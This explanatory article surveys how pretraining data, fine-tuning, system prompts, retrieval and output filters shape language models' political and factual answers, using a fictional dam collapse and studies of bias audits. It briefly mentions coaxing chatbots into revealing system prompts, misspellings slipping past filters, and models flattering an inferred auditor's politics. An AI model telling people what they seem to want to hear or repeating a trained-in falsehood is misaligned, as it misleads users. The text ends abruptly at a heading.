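# How Fine-Tuning and Content Filtering Change the Factual and Political Answers of Language Models

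## What decides how a language model answers a question?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which word or piece of a word is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek run on these models, and people ask them questions they once took to a search engine or a newspaper, including ones about wars, elections and governments. The answers depend on the texts the model learned from and on what people later did to the model and the software around it. At any of these stages, someone can emphasize a fact, soften it, omit it or replace it with a false one.

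If a chatbot describes a war and leaves out a massacre, the model may never have processed a text about the massacre, training may have taught it to avoid the subject, or a program on the company's server may have cut the sentence. The user cannot tell which from the answer alone. It therefore helps to distinguish what a model "knows" (meaning what at least one question can draw out of it), what it outputs in a given answer, and why it outputs that.

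### From training text to displayed answer

Before training a model, developers gather documents from across the internet, remove duplicates, and run content filters. A content filter at this stage is software that removes documents, usually because they contain private data or dangerous instructions, though developers can filter out any kind of content.

Pretraining comes next and is the first and largest training stage. The model processes billions or trillions of examples, and whenever it predicts the next piece of text badly, the training software slightly corrects its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which can continue almost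 any text but makes a poor assistant and often doesn't stop when it has answered. Its weights hold a lossy compression of the training documents, and it can't look up the originals.

Developers turn the base model into an assistant through post-training, which is all the later training that shapes its behaviour. Most of this is fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers to sample questions. In preference training, people or another model pick the best of several answers to a question, and the training makes similar answers more likely. If the raters prefer cautious answers about border disputes, the model becomes cautious about them. Both methods adjust the weights set in pretraining. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, warns against picturing fine-tuning as a removable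 filter over a neutral core, because it builds new habits into the same weights that hold the model's knowledge.

In ordinary use the weights stay fixed, and the product's software assembles a longer text around each question a user types. The text starts with the system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the operator (whoever runs the product, which may be the developer or a business renting access to the model). The earlier conversation and any documents that a search tool has just retrieved come next. These sources can conflict, so developers train models to rank them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a "chain of command" in which OpenAI's hard rules outrank the instructions of businesses and users, who can change many of the defaults.

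The model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the software picks one, usually with some randomness, so the same question can get an answer one time and a refusal the next. Many services also add content filters, which check the question before it reaches the model or the answer before it reaches the user, and block or replace anything they flag.

| Point of intervention | Who can act there | Cost | Goes along with a downloaded copy? |
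|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing and filtering training texts | Developer; a government that controls what people publish | Part of building a model: hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading system, per the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Yes |
| Fine-tuning, on examples or preferences | Developer; anyone at all, if the weights are public | Varies widely; the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a reported $10,000 or so for one fine-tune of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 | Yes |
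| System prompt | Operator | Minutes of writing | No |
| Retrieved documents | Operator; search provider; a government that blocks sites | Depends on the search tool | No |
| Filters on question and answer | Operator or developer, sometimes under legal orders | Extra software running on every message | No |
| Wording of the question | User | Nothing | No |

The last column matters because of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and train further. Lin's example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model. Part of its political censorship is in the weights, and part is in filters on the servers behind the official app. A downloaded copy runs without the server filters but keeps the censorship in the weights. A company that builds a product on the download may pass those restrictions on to customers who don't know about them, a risk that *Information Suppression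 in Large Language Models* (2025) calls "censorship leakage". Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, can also spread them. Outsiders can remove restrictions from open weights too, and Lin notes that several groups have retrained or edited R1 so that it answers questions it used to avoid. With a closed model, which people can reach only through the company's servers, outsiders can't tell which restrictions come from the weights and which come from filters.

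Governments usually influence a model through laws or informal pressure on its developer or operator, rather than by changing the model themselves. The company mostly decides whether users find out. OpenAI's *Our approach to localization* promises that any response that omits something for legal reasons will include a notice stating the type of information removed. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) encourages businesses that build on the company's models to follow its transparency principles but does not require them to.

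### Five ways an answer can change

A **refusal** openly declines the request and is the easiest change to notice and count. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) sort refusals into error messages, canned texts that come back word for word on unrelated questions, and refusals newly written by the model. They take error messages and canned texts as signs of a filter outside the model, and newly written refusals as signs of fine-tuning.

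A **deflection** avoids the request without openly declining it. In an example from *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025), someone asks what share of the budget should go to schools, and the model answers that schools serve students between 5 and 18. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) describes other deflections that send the user to official channels or bury the point in qualifications. Some deflections look like help. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) describes answers in which DeepSeek, asked to repeat a text, neither repeated it nor explicitly refused.

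An **omission** is a relevant fact missing from an answer that otherwise looks complete. For example, a biography of Stalin might not mention the accusations of genocide against him. Every answer leaves out most facts about its subject, so calling something an omission requires a judgment about what the answer should have included.

With **narrative steering**, the user gets a full answer framed in favour of one party's account. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, grades this for Chinese politics on a scale from 1 (established facts and several perspectives) to 5 (party talking points and denial of established facts). The top of that scale overlaps with the last category, the **false statement**, but the two are distinct because a writer can steer a reader a long way using only true sentences.

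False statements are also poor evidence of intent. Language models produce unintended fluent errors ("hallucinations"), and Noels and colleagues don't count these as censorship because a company is unlikely to deliberately train a model to make them.

An audit's findings depend on which behaviors it counts. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) counts only explicit refusals, not omissions or selective framing, so a model that answered every question with the government's version of events would count as fully open.

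### Questions of fact and questions of value

Whether a change in a model's answer is a fault depends partly on the kind of question. Evidence can, at least in principle, settle questions of fact, such as how many people died or who signed the order. People who agree on all the evidence may still disagree on questions of value, such as what is fair or what somebody ought to do. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) takes a common position, calling for factual accuracy and for neutrality on most lawful questions of value. A chatbot can defensibly refuse to say which party deserves a vote, but not to give an election result.

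Many political questions involve both facts and values. Answering "Does the government spend too much on schools?" requires knowing how much it spends, and perhaps what the money achieves, but budget figures can't settle whether that is too much. A good answer gives the figures and explains what the disagreement is about. However, Fisher and colleagues point out that if a user asks what the share should be, and the model replies that it is currently 30%, the user may take the current figure as a recommendation.

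### A worked example: the dam

Suppose a fictional dam, the Orlin dam, collapses during heavy rain that it was designed to withstand, killing forty people. A public inquiry finds that a cracked spillway gave way, and that the owner, Orlin Power, had put off the repair for three years against its own engineers' warnings. A chatbot asked why the dam failed should mention the rain, the spillway and the postponed repair, but Orlin Power wants it to mention only the rain. Suppose also that the company finds someone willing to help at every stage of building and running the chatbot.

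If the developer filters the inquiry's report and the press coverage out of the training texts, the model answers that the dam "collapsed during heavy rain". It omits the cause because it never learned it, so rewording the question won't help, but pasting the report into the chat will. Filtering is the most thorough method but also the clumsiest, since a few forum posts that slip past the filter may be enough to teach the model what happened.

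Supervised fine-tuning is more precise. The developer adds a few hundred sample answers that blame "an unprecedented storm", and the model learns to repeat this false explanation. Inconsistent answers can reveal the training. The model blames the storm when asked directly, but it may well list Orlin when asked for examples of disasters that followed delayed maintenance, because the sample answers covered only the direct question. If the developer has published the base model, that version may still connect the owner with the collapse.

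Preference training leaves less evidence. If raters mark down any answer that names the dam's owner, the model shifts towards answers like "experts point to many factors, and the owner has since invested heavily in safety". Both claims could be true, but the answer as a whole is narrative steering. One answer wouldn't prove this, but a pattern might appear if someone asked about twenty other dams and found the model blunt about all their owners.

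Orlin Power needs only one sentence in a system prompt to tell the model to send questions about the dam to the company's information page. Its users are then referred to that page instead of getting an answer, while someone who asks the same model the same question in another product is told the cause. Users can sometimes coax a chatbot into printing its system prompt.

The search tool can also influence the answer. If it skips the inquiry's website and ranks the owner's press release first, the model may summarise the press release faithfully and link to it. Readers can then see the press release in the list of sources, but not the pages the search passed over.

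Filters on questions and answers also affect what the user sees. A filter that blocks every question containing "Orlin" and "collapse" produces a refusal, either an error or a fixed sentence, though a misspelling may get past it. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) treats server error codes on sensitive questions as a sign of this kind of filter. A filter that checks answers can let the correct explanation start to appear and then replace it with a stock message, which shows the user that the model could produce the fact. A downloaded copy of the model has neither filter, and *R1dacted* (2025) describes this difference between web chatbots and the same models run locally.

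When a chatbot explains why it answered as it did, the explanation is just more generated text. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, warns that such explanations are unreliable even when they sound confident. The other traces are also only clues. A model might treat Orlin Power leniently because the newspapers in its training data mostly quoted the company's spokesman, even if nobody at the developer had considered the dam. The Oversight Board examined only outputs and says it could not determine causes from them.

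### Why no model is unaltered

There is no neutral original with which to compare an altered model. The base model comes closest, but it already reflects which documents the developer collected and which people and languages are most common on the internet. Turning it into a usable assistant requires someone to decide what a good answer looks like. Three American advocacy groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), make this argument in comments to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, opposing its proposed policy on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI. Although the groups were advocating a position, Lin agrees with them on the technical point, and OpenAI itself describes deciding what counts as "helpful and safe" as "inherently value-laden".

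Political neutrality doesn't provide an unbiased baseline either. Fisher and colleagues argue that the middle ground between left and right is itself a political position, and that saying nothing tends to favour the stronger side. At Orlin, for example, saying nothing benefits the owner.

The cause of the collapse is still a matter of fact, and how anyone trained the model doesn't change whether Orlin Power postponed the repair. Even the advocacy groups, who call accuracy an incoherent standard for a language model's behaviour as a whole, accept that individual factual claims in an answer can be right or wrong. The missing baseline does rule out the claim that a model would be truthful if people left it alone.

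So researchers compare one altered system with another. Lin recommends comparing the base model with its fine-tuned version while keeping any outside filters the same, which isolates the effect of the fine-tuning. Comparing a downloaded copy with the company's own service isolates the effect of the service. Frank uses matched questions, pairing the Tiananmen killings of 1989 with the shooting of students at Kent State University in Ohio in 1970, to see whether a model treats similar events alike. No two events match exactly, so a critic can always attribute different answers to differences between the events. To detect omissions, Noels and colleagues compare a model's answer with those of other models, and expect it to include a fact if enough of them mention it. This method fails when all the models have learned from the same thin coverage.

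For questions of value, the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* proposes asking people on each side whether an answer represents their view fairly, then choosing the answer whose lowest approval from any side is highest. This seems a sensible way to judge answers about whether the state should take over private dams, but it would be a bad way to judge answers about why this dam collapsed, because Orlin Power would never approve the true answer.

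## How can a political slant or an omission be measured?

Researchers can give a model a political questionnaire, ask people to rate its answers, compare how it answers matched questions, count its refusals, or check its answers against known facts. These methods measure different things, so a model can look heavily slanted on one and fairly balanced on another.

### Political questionnaires

The easiest method is to give the model a quiz written for people. Researchers often use the Political Compass Test, a website with 62 propositions such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". The options run from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral choice. The site converts the answers into two scores between −10 and +10, one for economics (left to right) and one for social questions (libertarian to authoritarian). Language models usually score as left-libertarian.

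Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, reviewed 12 papers that had given models the Political Compass Test and found that 10 used prompts meant to force a choice. Without that pressure, Zephyr and three of the four GPT models they tried gave no valid answers, and no model gave them more than 76% of the time. In a sample of 100 invalid answers, 63 argued both sides and 6 were refusals. Forcing a choice therefore hides how these models normally respond to political questions.

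Small changes of wording also change the scores. Asking GPT-3.5 to "state its opinion" of the propositions, rather than how it "perceives" them, moved its scores from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4), a larger gap than the one between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test in 2020. Across ten wordings, GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 propositions. Its scores stayed in the left-libertarian quarter throughout, so the test seems to show the rough direction of a slant but not its size.

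Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, looked for the causes of such shifts. They fine-tuned each of four small open-weight models on eight datasets and collected almost 2,700 test results. Four datasets were political, and four were neutral, such as film reviews and summaries of scientific papers. The settings that control randomness barely affected the scores, but question framing and fine-tuning both changed them. Fine-tuning changed between 27% and 60% of individual answers, depending on the model. The political datasets did not have a consistently larger effect. The Llama model, for example, changed 51% of its answers after training on general conversations and 42% after training on political ones.

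People don't change their politics after reading neutral text, so Kamal and colleagues doubt that the test measures the same thing in models as in people. The shifts may also be real, and almost any fine-tuning may disturb the tendencies that produce a model's political answers. Either way, a researcher who fine-tunes a model on partisan text and sees its score change should check how much the score changes after fine-tuning on the same amount of film reviews.

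The score also depends on who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models 500 survey questions that divide Americans by party. With no information about the asker, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70–77% of the questions. Adding "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" cut this to 14–43%, while a progressive Democrat's introduction raised it to 85–93%. The drop was larger than the rise partly because a score of 75% has more room to fall. When asked what the unidentified asker wanted to hear, the models chose the Democrats' answer 75% of the time. The usual audit may therefore partly measure sycophancy, with the models telling an imagined academic what that person seems to want to hear. Users who don't mention their politics still get answers that lean left.

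Instructions to play a character move the scores even more. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) had models take the Political Compass Test as 200,000 invented people. Labelling these characters "right leaning authoritarian" moved a large Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba by an average of 5.6 points on the economic scale and 6.9 on the social one. A single test result is therefore weak evidence of such a model's political slant.

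### Letting the public judge

Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Andrew Hall and Justin Grimmer of Stanford University asked ordinary readers to judge slant instead. They collected 180,126 evaluations from 10,007 Americans, covering 24 models and 30 political topics, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). The questions named both options, as in "Should the federal minimum wage be significantly increased or remain at its current level?", quoted by Shibu (2025) in *These Are the Most (and Least) Biased AI Models*. The raters compared anonymous answers in pairs and said whether one, both or neither was biased, and in which direction.

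Raters from both parties judged nearly all the models to lean towards the Democrats, though Republicans saw a stronger lean. Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* reports that OpenAI's o3 had an average slant of −0.17, where negative numbers mean a lean towards Democrats, and that raters saw a left slant on 27 of the 30 topics. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged −0.02, with no slant on 21 topics, a left slant on six and a right slant on three. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) groups the models by company and reports that OpenAI's slant was four times Google's and that Elon Musk's xAI had the second-strongest slant. On average, Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

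An Alibaba model, for example, argued for abolishing the death penalty on the grounds that execution allows no second chance. It didn't mention victims' families or deterrence, and raters judged the answer left-leaning. A Google model, instructed to be neutral, presented strong arguments from both sides, and raters judged its answer less biased.

The study's best feature is that Democrats as well as Republicans saw a left slant, so it is hard to dismiss as a Republican complaint. But the study measures how answers look to American readers, who can only object to a missing fact if they know it. An answer that blamed the Orlin dam's collapse entirely on rain would probably look neutral to anyone who hadn't read the inquiry. Hall also warns that neutral-looking answers may be wrong and correct ones may look slanted.

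### The Washington Post test

In June 2026 the *Washington Post* asked newer models the questions from the same study (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). The system prompt limited each answer to 30 words at a ninth-grade reading level, and a reporter marked whether the answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning ones once. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* lists the left-only shares for the other models: 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 50% for Arya (which the right-wing platform Gab markets as conservative), 43% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, 40% for xAI's Grok 4.3, and 7% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini gave both sides in the other 93% of its answers. OpenAI told the *Post* that it couldn't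 replicate the findings, and Anthropic objected that the test doesn't reflect how most people use its products.

The LessWrong forum post *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* tested that objection. Its author, a sharp critic of the *Post*'s article, got similar results with the *Post*'s prompt and then removed the restrictions one at a time. The last step also dropped questions about fringe positions, keeping only questions where at least 30% of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favour the right-leaning one.

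| Set-up | GPT-5.5, left-only answers | Claude Opus 4.8, left-only answers |
|---|---|---|
| *Post*'s published result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No system prompt at all | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No system prompt, no fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

Even the instruction "Do not give the essay a title" seemed to make a difference, perhaps because the word "essay" suggests arguing for one side, but the difference was within the margin of error.

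The *Post*'s result still shows that GPT-5.5 nearly always kept the left-leaning argument when it had room for only one. But most users don't impose a 30-word limit, so the 80% figure is a poor guide to what they read. Counting the sides also misses slant in answers that mention both but favour one. When AI models rescored the answers for this in the LessWrong analysis, 72.6% of GPT-5.5's showed at least some preference for the left, although only 21.1% failed to give right-leaning arguments real consideration. Of Claude's answers, 29.5% showed a leftward preference, and all of those seriously considered right-leaning arguments.

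### Is a one-sided answer biased?

An answer might give only one side's arguments because the evidence favours that side. The LessWrong post gives the example of tariffs, which tend to do harm according to ample evidence. Republicans used to cite that evidence, but the *Post*'s scoring counts an answer against tariffs as left-leaning. The *Post*'s question about whether the United States should conquer new territory for resources has a similar problem, because "yes" isn't the usual conservative answer. Gemini, the most balanced model in the test, was the only one to offer an argument for conquest.

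Rewarding balance on every question can produce silly answers. Hall, in *AI's Political Architecture*, recalls that in February 2024 someone asked Gemini whether Musk's memes or Hitler had harmed society more, and Gemini said it was up to each individual to decide. That answer would have received full marks on a test that counted how many sides a response presented.

However, evidence can't explain every one-sided answer. GPT-5.5 also endorsed abolishing the electoral college, which is largely a question of values, so leaving out the other side is a slant by most standards. For questions of fact, a better test would include some where the evidence is unwelcome to the left, such as the effect of rent control on housing supply. A model that reports findings equally plainly whichever side they favor is following the evidence, or at least treating the sides alike. If it adds caveats only when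 the findings are unwelcome to the left, it has a slant, even if every caveat is true.

### Matched questions

That comparison is a loose form of the matched questions that Frank used. In a stricter form, the two prompts differ in only one detail, such as the place name in studies of Chinese models. In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) wrote scenarios in which one country commits a crime against another, then swapped the countries and kept everything else the same, including the date and town names. They asked seven open-weight models to classify the act under law, rate its severity, and defend each side. An AI judge scored each pair of answers from 0 (no meaningful difference) to 15, based on differences in wording, severity, depth of argument, legal standards and blame.

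Two long answers always differ somewhat, so the study needed a baseline to tell bias from ordinary inconsistency. Abboud and colleagues ran the same scenarios with invented countries, such as Estrygon and Barataria, and with real pairs that have no recent conflict, such as France and Germany. All seven models were less even-handed about countries in conflict or tension than about these controls. The gap ranged from 0.50 points for Google's Gemma-4-31B to 2.11 for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B. When they reworded a prompt's opening sentence but kept the same countries, the answers still differed considerably. Swapping the countries added another 1.24 points to that difference.

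Left-wing and right-wing topics are harder to match than two countries in an invented war. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) pair topics such as socialism and capitalism, or Obama and Reagan. When they asked GPT-5.5 to criticise Christianity, it listed ten kinds of harm. For Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack" and offered a shorter critique that mostly blamed governments and extremists. Some differences within such pairs may be justified, as with Tiananmen and Kent State.

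Phan and colleagues score how closely the rhetoric matches within each pair, and separately how helpful the answers are. A model could score well on the first measure by hedging every answer, or on the second by arguing whatever the user requests. Because the helpfulness score is an average over all answers, it doesn't show whether one side got more of the unhelpful ones.

GPT-5.5 scored 38.0% on matching rhetoric and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 40.5%, although the two models were 73 points apart in the *Post*'s test. This is probably because the *Post* asked open questions, which invite a survey of both sides, while Phan and colleagues asked for praise or criticism. Gemini gives balanced overviews but isn't necessarily even-handed when asked to take a side.

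Matched questions also can't detect an error that affects both answers in a pair equally. For example, a model that falsely excused every country's war crimes would get a perfect score for consistency.

The language of a prompt can affect measured political slant more than the choice of model does. *Clash of Languages* (2026) compares 11 models' supposedly neutral passages on political topics with their arguments for and against. Changing the prompt's language moved the neutral point by 0.284 units on the study's scale, while changing the model moved it by 0.085. An audit in English may therefore be a poor guide to the same model's answers in other languages.

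### Counting refusals and omissions

A chatbot's measured rate of non-compliance depends on whether deflections count as well as refusals. Suppose a researcher asks a chatbot 100 times why the Orlin dam collapsed. It refuses 5 times, deflects 25 times (perhaps by explaining how dams work) and answers the other 70. Its non-compliance rate is 5% if only refusals count and 30% if deflections count too. A rival chatbot that refuses 20 times and deflects 5 times would have rates of 20% and 25%, so it would look four times worse on the first measure but slightly better on the second.

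Even careful readers disagree about what counts as a refusal. When two members of Röttger's team labelled those 100 invalid answers, they disagreed about whether 10 of them were refusals, which is more than the 6 refusals they finally agreed on. A total can also hide a difference in how often each side is refused. In *Clash of Languages*, refusals to argue against a proposition outnumbered refusals to argue for it by almost three to one, mostly because of three of the 11 models.

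Neither count measures omissions. Noels and colleagues therefore measure "hard" censorship (refusals) separately from "soft" censorship (selective omission). For the dam, a researcher could list the essential facts before reading any answers: the rain, the cracked spillway and the postponed repair. If 28 of the 70 full answers leave out the repair, 58 of the 100 users are not told about it (those 28 and the 30 who got no full answer), although the refusal rate is still 5%.

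The researcher could then ask directly whether the owner had postponed any repairs. If the chatbot usually answers yes and gives the right details, it had learned the fact but left it out. A wrong answer is harder to interpret, because the model may never have learned the fact or may have learned to deny it. The test must also allow long enough answers, since a 30-word limit would force the chatbot to omit something.

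### AI models as judges

Reading thousands of answers is slow, so researchers often have another language model score them. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) lists known faults of such judges, including a preference for whichever answer comes first or last, for longer answers, and for the judge's own writing. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found that the preference for length had almost vanished in the 21 judges it tested, but that some judges moved up to 14 places in the rankings between benchmarks. It also warns that repeating a test can hide a bias towards one position, since a judge that always picks the first answer is perfectly consistent even though its choices are useless.

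AI judges do best on narrow tasks. The *Post* had a small OpenAI model label the same answers as the reporter, and the two agreed in 98% of cases. That task only required spotting whether left- or right-leaning arguments were present, which is easier than judging how slanted a text feels. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), the average score of three AI judges had a correlation of 0.626 with the average of three people's ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement. That is high enough to show a trend over many answers but too low to settle a dispute about one of them. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) found that human raters also struggled to score individual answers consistently, so their ratings aren't a firm standard either.

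Hall reports that AI ratings of slant often differ from those of the Americans in the user study, and objects to companies using their own models to grade themselves, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done. Using another company's model doesn't fully solve the problem. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* notes that Claude and GPT-5 seem to weigh the same grading instructions differently.

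Abboud and colleagues took more precautions than most researchers. Their judge, a Claude model, did not score other Claude models and read each pair of answers in both orders. They repeated the scoring with a second judge, hid the country names in a subset of answers, and had two people score 50 pairs independently. The two judges ranked the models similarly, and hiding the names made little difference.

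### How long a result lasts

Companies replace their models every few months, and the rankings change with them. xAI's models were the second most left-slanted in the spring 2025 user study. When the same researchers repeated the study with models released by late summer, xAI's Grok came first. In the *Post*'s test the following June, Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, though it gave left-only answers even more often.

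The first two of those results used the same method, so comparing them can show a change in the rankings. The *Post*'s test used a different method, so DeepSeek's move from roughly neutral in 2025 to 70% left-only in 2026 could come from a new model, the word limit, or the switch from public raters to a reporter. OpenAI had already released the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol when the LessWrong author tested GPT-5.5.

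A researcher can keep a copy of an open-weight model and repeat the test years later, which is one reason Abboud and colleagues tested only open-weight models. Once a company withdraws a closed model, nobody outside can repeat the audit, and researchers have only what the auditors saved, which is often little. Of the 12 Political Compass papers that Röttger and colleagues reviewed, eight didn't report the settings they had used to generate the answers.

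## How much do the training texts already decide?

A base model learns to continue text the way its training documents usually do, so it can lean to one side before anyone fine-tunes it. If most documents about the minimum wage argue for raising it, the model is more likely to produce arguments for raising it. If a government has deleted nearly every account of an event, the model has little text from which to learn about it. When a finished chatbot shows a slant, fine-tuning may therefore have created it, strengthened it or left it in place, and testing the chatbot can't show which.

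### Left and right in the training data

The big commercial developers keep their training data secret, so *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) examines three models with public training data: OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. The researchers took large random samples of the documents and had two language models label each one as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

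About 95% of the pretraining documents were neutral, mostly because they had nothing to do with politics. Among the rest, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every collection, with ratios between 1.7:1 and 2.6:1. OLMo's post-training data contained less political content, but the ratio was higher, at 6.3:1 in the supervised fine-tuning examples and 4.5:1 in the preference data. The labelling models missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones, so the real gap may be wider.

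Ceron and colleagues then compared the opinions in the documents with the models' answers to 239 statements from European voting-advice tools. Across eight policy areas, such as migration and welfare, the average correlation was 0.88. On law and order, most of the collections leaned only weakly, and so did most of the models. OLMo's base model already leaned in the same directions as its fine-tuned versions.

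This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the texts caused the lean. Each correlation rests on only eight points. The pretraining collections are also so similar (their average correlation is 0.96) that a model would probably match another model's training data about as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues didn't train the same model on a different political mix, and they say their result isn't causal.

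To measure how much fine-tuning shifted a chatbot's political slant, we need to know its base model's slant. Suppose a finished chatbot takes the left-leaning side on 70% of questions. If its base model did so on 65%, fine-tuning added five percentage points, and if the base model did so on 50%, it added twenty. The comparison is difficult because base models often don't answer the question, and a score near the middle may reflect confused answers rather than moderate ones. OLMo's slant started before fine-tuning, although its fine-tuning examples were more one-sided than the web text.

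### What censorship leaves out

Censorship also leaves gaps in training data. *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021) compares Chinese Wikipedia, which China has blocked completely since 2015, with Baidu Baike, a similar site that reviews every edit before publishing it. By 2019, Baidu Baike had 16 times as many entries, which makes it attractive as training data. It had no entry for the "June 4th Incident" (the Tiananmen killings), and the site returned an error when Yang and Roberts tried to create a similar one. Its rules allow only government media as sources on sensitive subjects.

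The block also weakened Wikipedia itself. After an earlier block in 2005, even users who weren't blocked contributed less, probably because they had lost much of their audience. Censorship in one country can therefore reduce how much people write elsewhere.

Yang and Roberts looked at word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place words close together if they tend to occur together. Words for democracy, freedom and protest had different associations depending on which encyclopedia the embeddings came from. This difference also affected a program that classified news headlines as positive or negative, even though the rest of its training data was the same. Embeddings are much simpler than today's language models, but a larger model could pick up a censor's preferences in the same way, even if its training texts contained no false sentences.

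Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025) call this "censorship bias" in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*. They asked the same questions in the simplified characters used in mainland China and in the traditional characters used in Taiwan and Hong Kong. For all seven American models they tested, the answers differed significantly on at least one measure, with the simplified answers closer to censored text or less opinionated. Requiring a difference on only one of several measures is a fairly weak test, though.

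### From state media to chatbot answers

Governments add text as well as censor it. Waight, Yang and colleagues ran five studies on China and a sixth on other countries to see whether state media affects chatbots (*State media control influences large language models*, *Nature*, May 2026).

They first searched CulturaX, a public collection of web text that includes about 190 million Chinese documents. They looked for passages from newspaper articles that followed a government script and from an official app that teaches "Xi Jinping Thought". A document counted as a match if it shared so many five-word sequences with one of these texts that human readers would usually suspect copying. About 3.1 million documents (1.64%) matched. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matches came from a known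 government or news site, so a developer who excluded those sites would still collect most of this text.

This is 12 times the number of documents that Waight and colleagues found when they searched for text copied from Chinese Wikipedia in the same way. The paper also gives a ratio of 41, but that is a less fair comparison because it counts copied passages anywhere on the web against pages on Chinese Wikipedia alone.

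Next they looked for traces of state media in commercial models. They took 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were typical of state media, gave each model the first ten words, and checked whether it produced the rest almost exactly. The models did this for between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as for phrases typical of other Chinese web pages. A model is unlikely to do this unless the phrase was in its training data. These first two studies show that state media text is in the training data, but they don't show that it changes any answers.

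In the third study, unlike the first two, the researchers changed the training text themselves, so it can show cause and effect. They continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model with very little Chinese in its training data, on one of three sets of Chinese documents: scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar topics, or ordinary web text from CulturaX. All versions then got the same fine-tuning in English. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer about the Chinese government than the original model did in nearly 80% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no change. The other two sets also made the answers more favourable, but less so. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democracy.

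So state media can shift a model's answers, and it shifts them more than other Chinese text does. How much it shifts commercial models is much less clear. The experiment put the scripted articles at the end of pretraining, when text tends to have more influence, and trained the model on nothing else during that stage. In CulturaX, only about one Chinese document in 61 matched state media. Waight and colleagues got similar results with Llama 3.1, but they describe the experiment as showing a plausible mechanism rather than imitating how companies train their models.

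To test commercial models, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in Chinese and in English, then translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare them without knowing which language each prompt was in. For questions about China, the assistants judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable 75.3% of the time. For other questions, they did so 52.8% of the time, which is close to chance. When AI models judged the answers, larger models showed a bigger gap, with the answer to the Chinese prompt rated more favourable 84.0% of the time for GPT-4o and 72.6% for GPT-3.5.

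Since only the language changed, the language caused the difference, but the comparison can't show that state media is the reason. People who write in Chinese may think better of China, or the companies may have fine-tuned their models differently in the two languages. Several models also described Russia and North Korea more favourably in Chinese, but not Britain or the United States. National pride alone would be unlikely to produce this pattern, which favours the state-media explanation.

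The fifth study repeated the comparison with real questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, 822 from ChatGPT users and 130 from Chinese question-and-answer sites. The answers were again more favourable in Chinese, so the gap isn't limited to questions invented by researchers. This result adds no evidence about the cause.

The last study covered 37 countries, chosen because each is home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language, so its own media probably supply much of the text about its politics. The less press freedom a country had, the more answers in its own language tended to flatter its government, compared with answers in English. In countries with a free press, there was little difference, or the answers in the national language were slightly less favourable. This is a correlation, and countries with unfree media differ in other ways too, including how much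 their citizens publish online. Waight and colleagues ruled out one alternative, that some languages produce friendlier answers about everything, by asking about the United States and China in the same languages and finding no such pattern.

### The same tests on newer models

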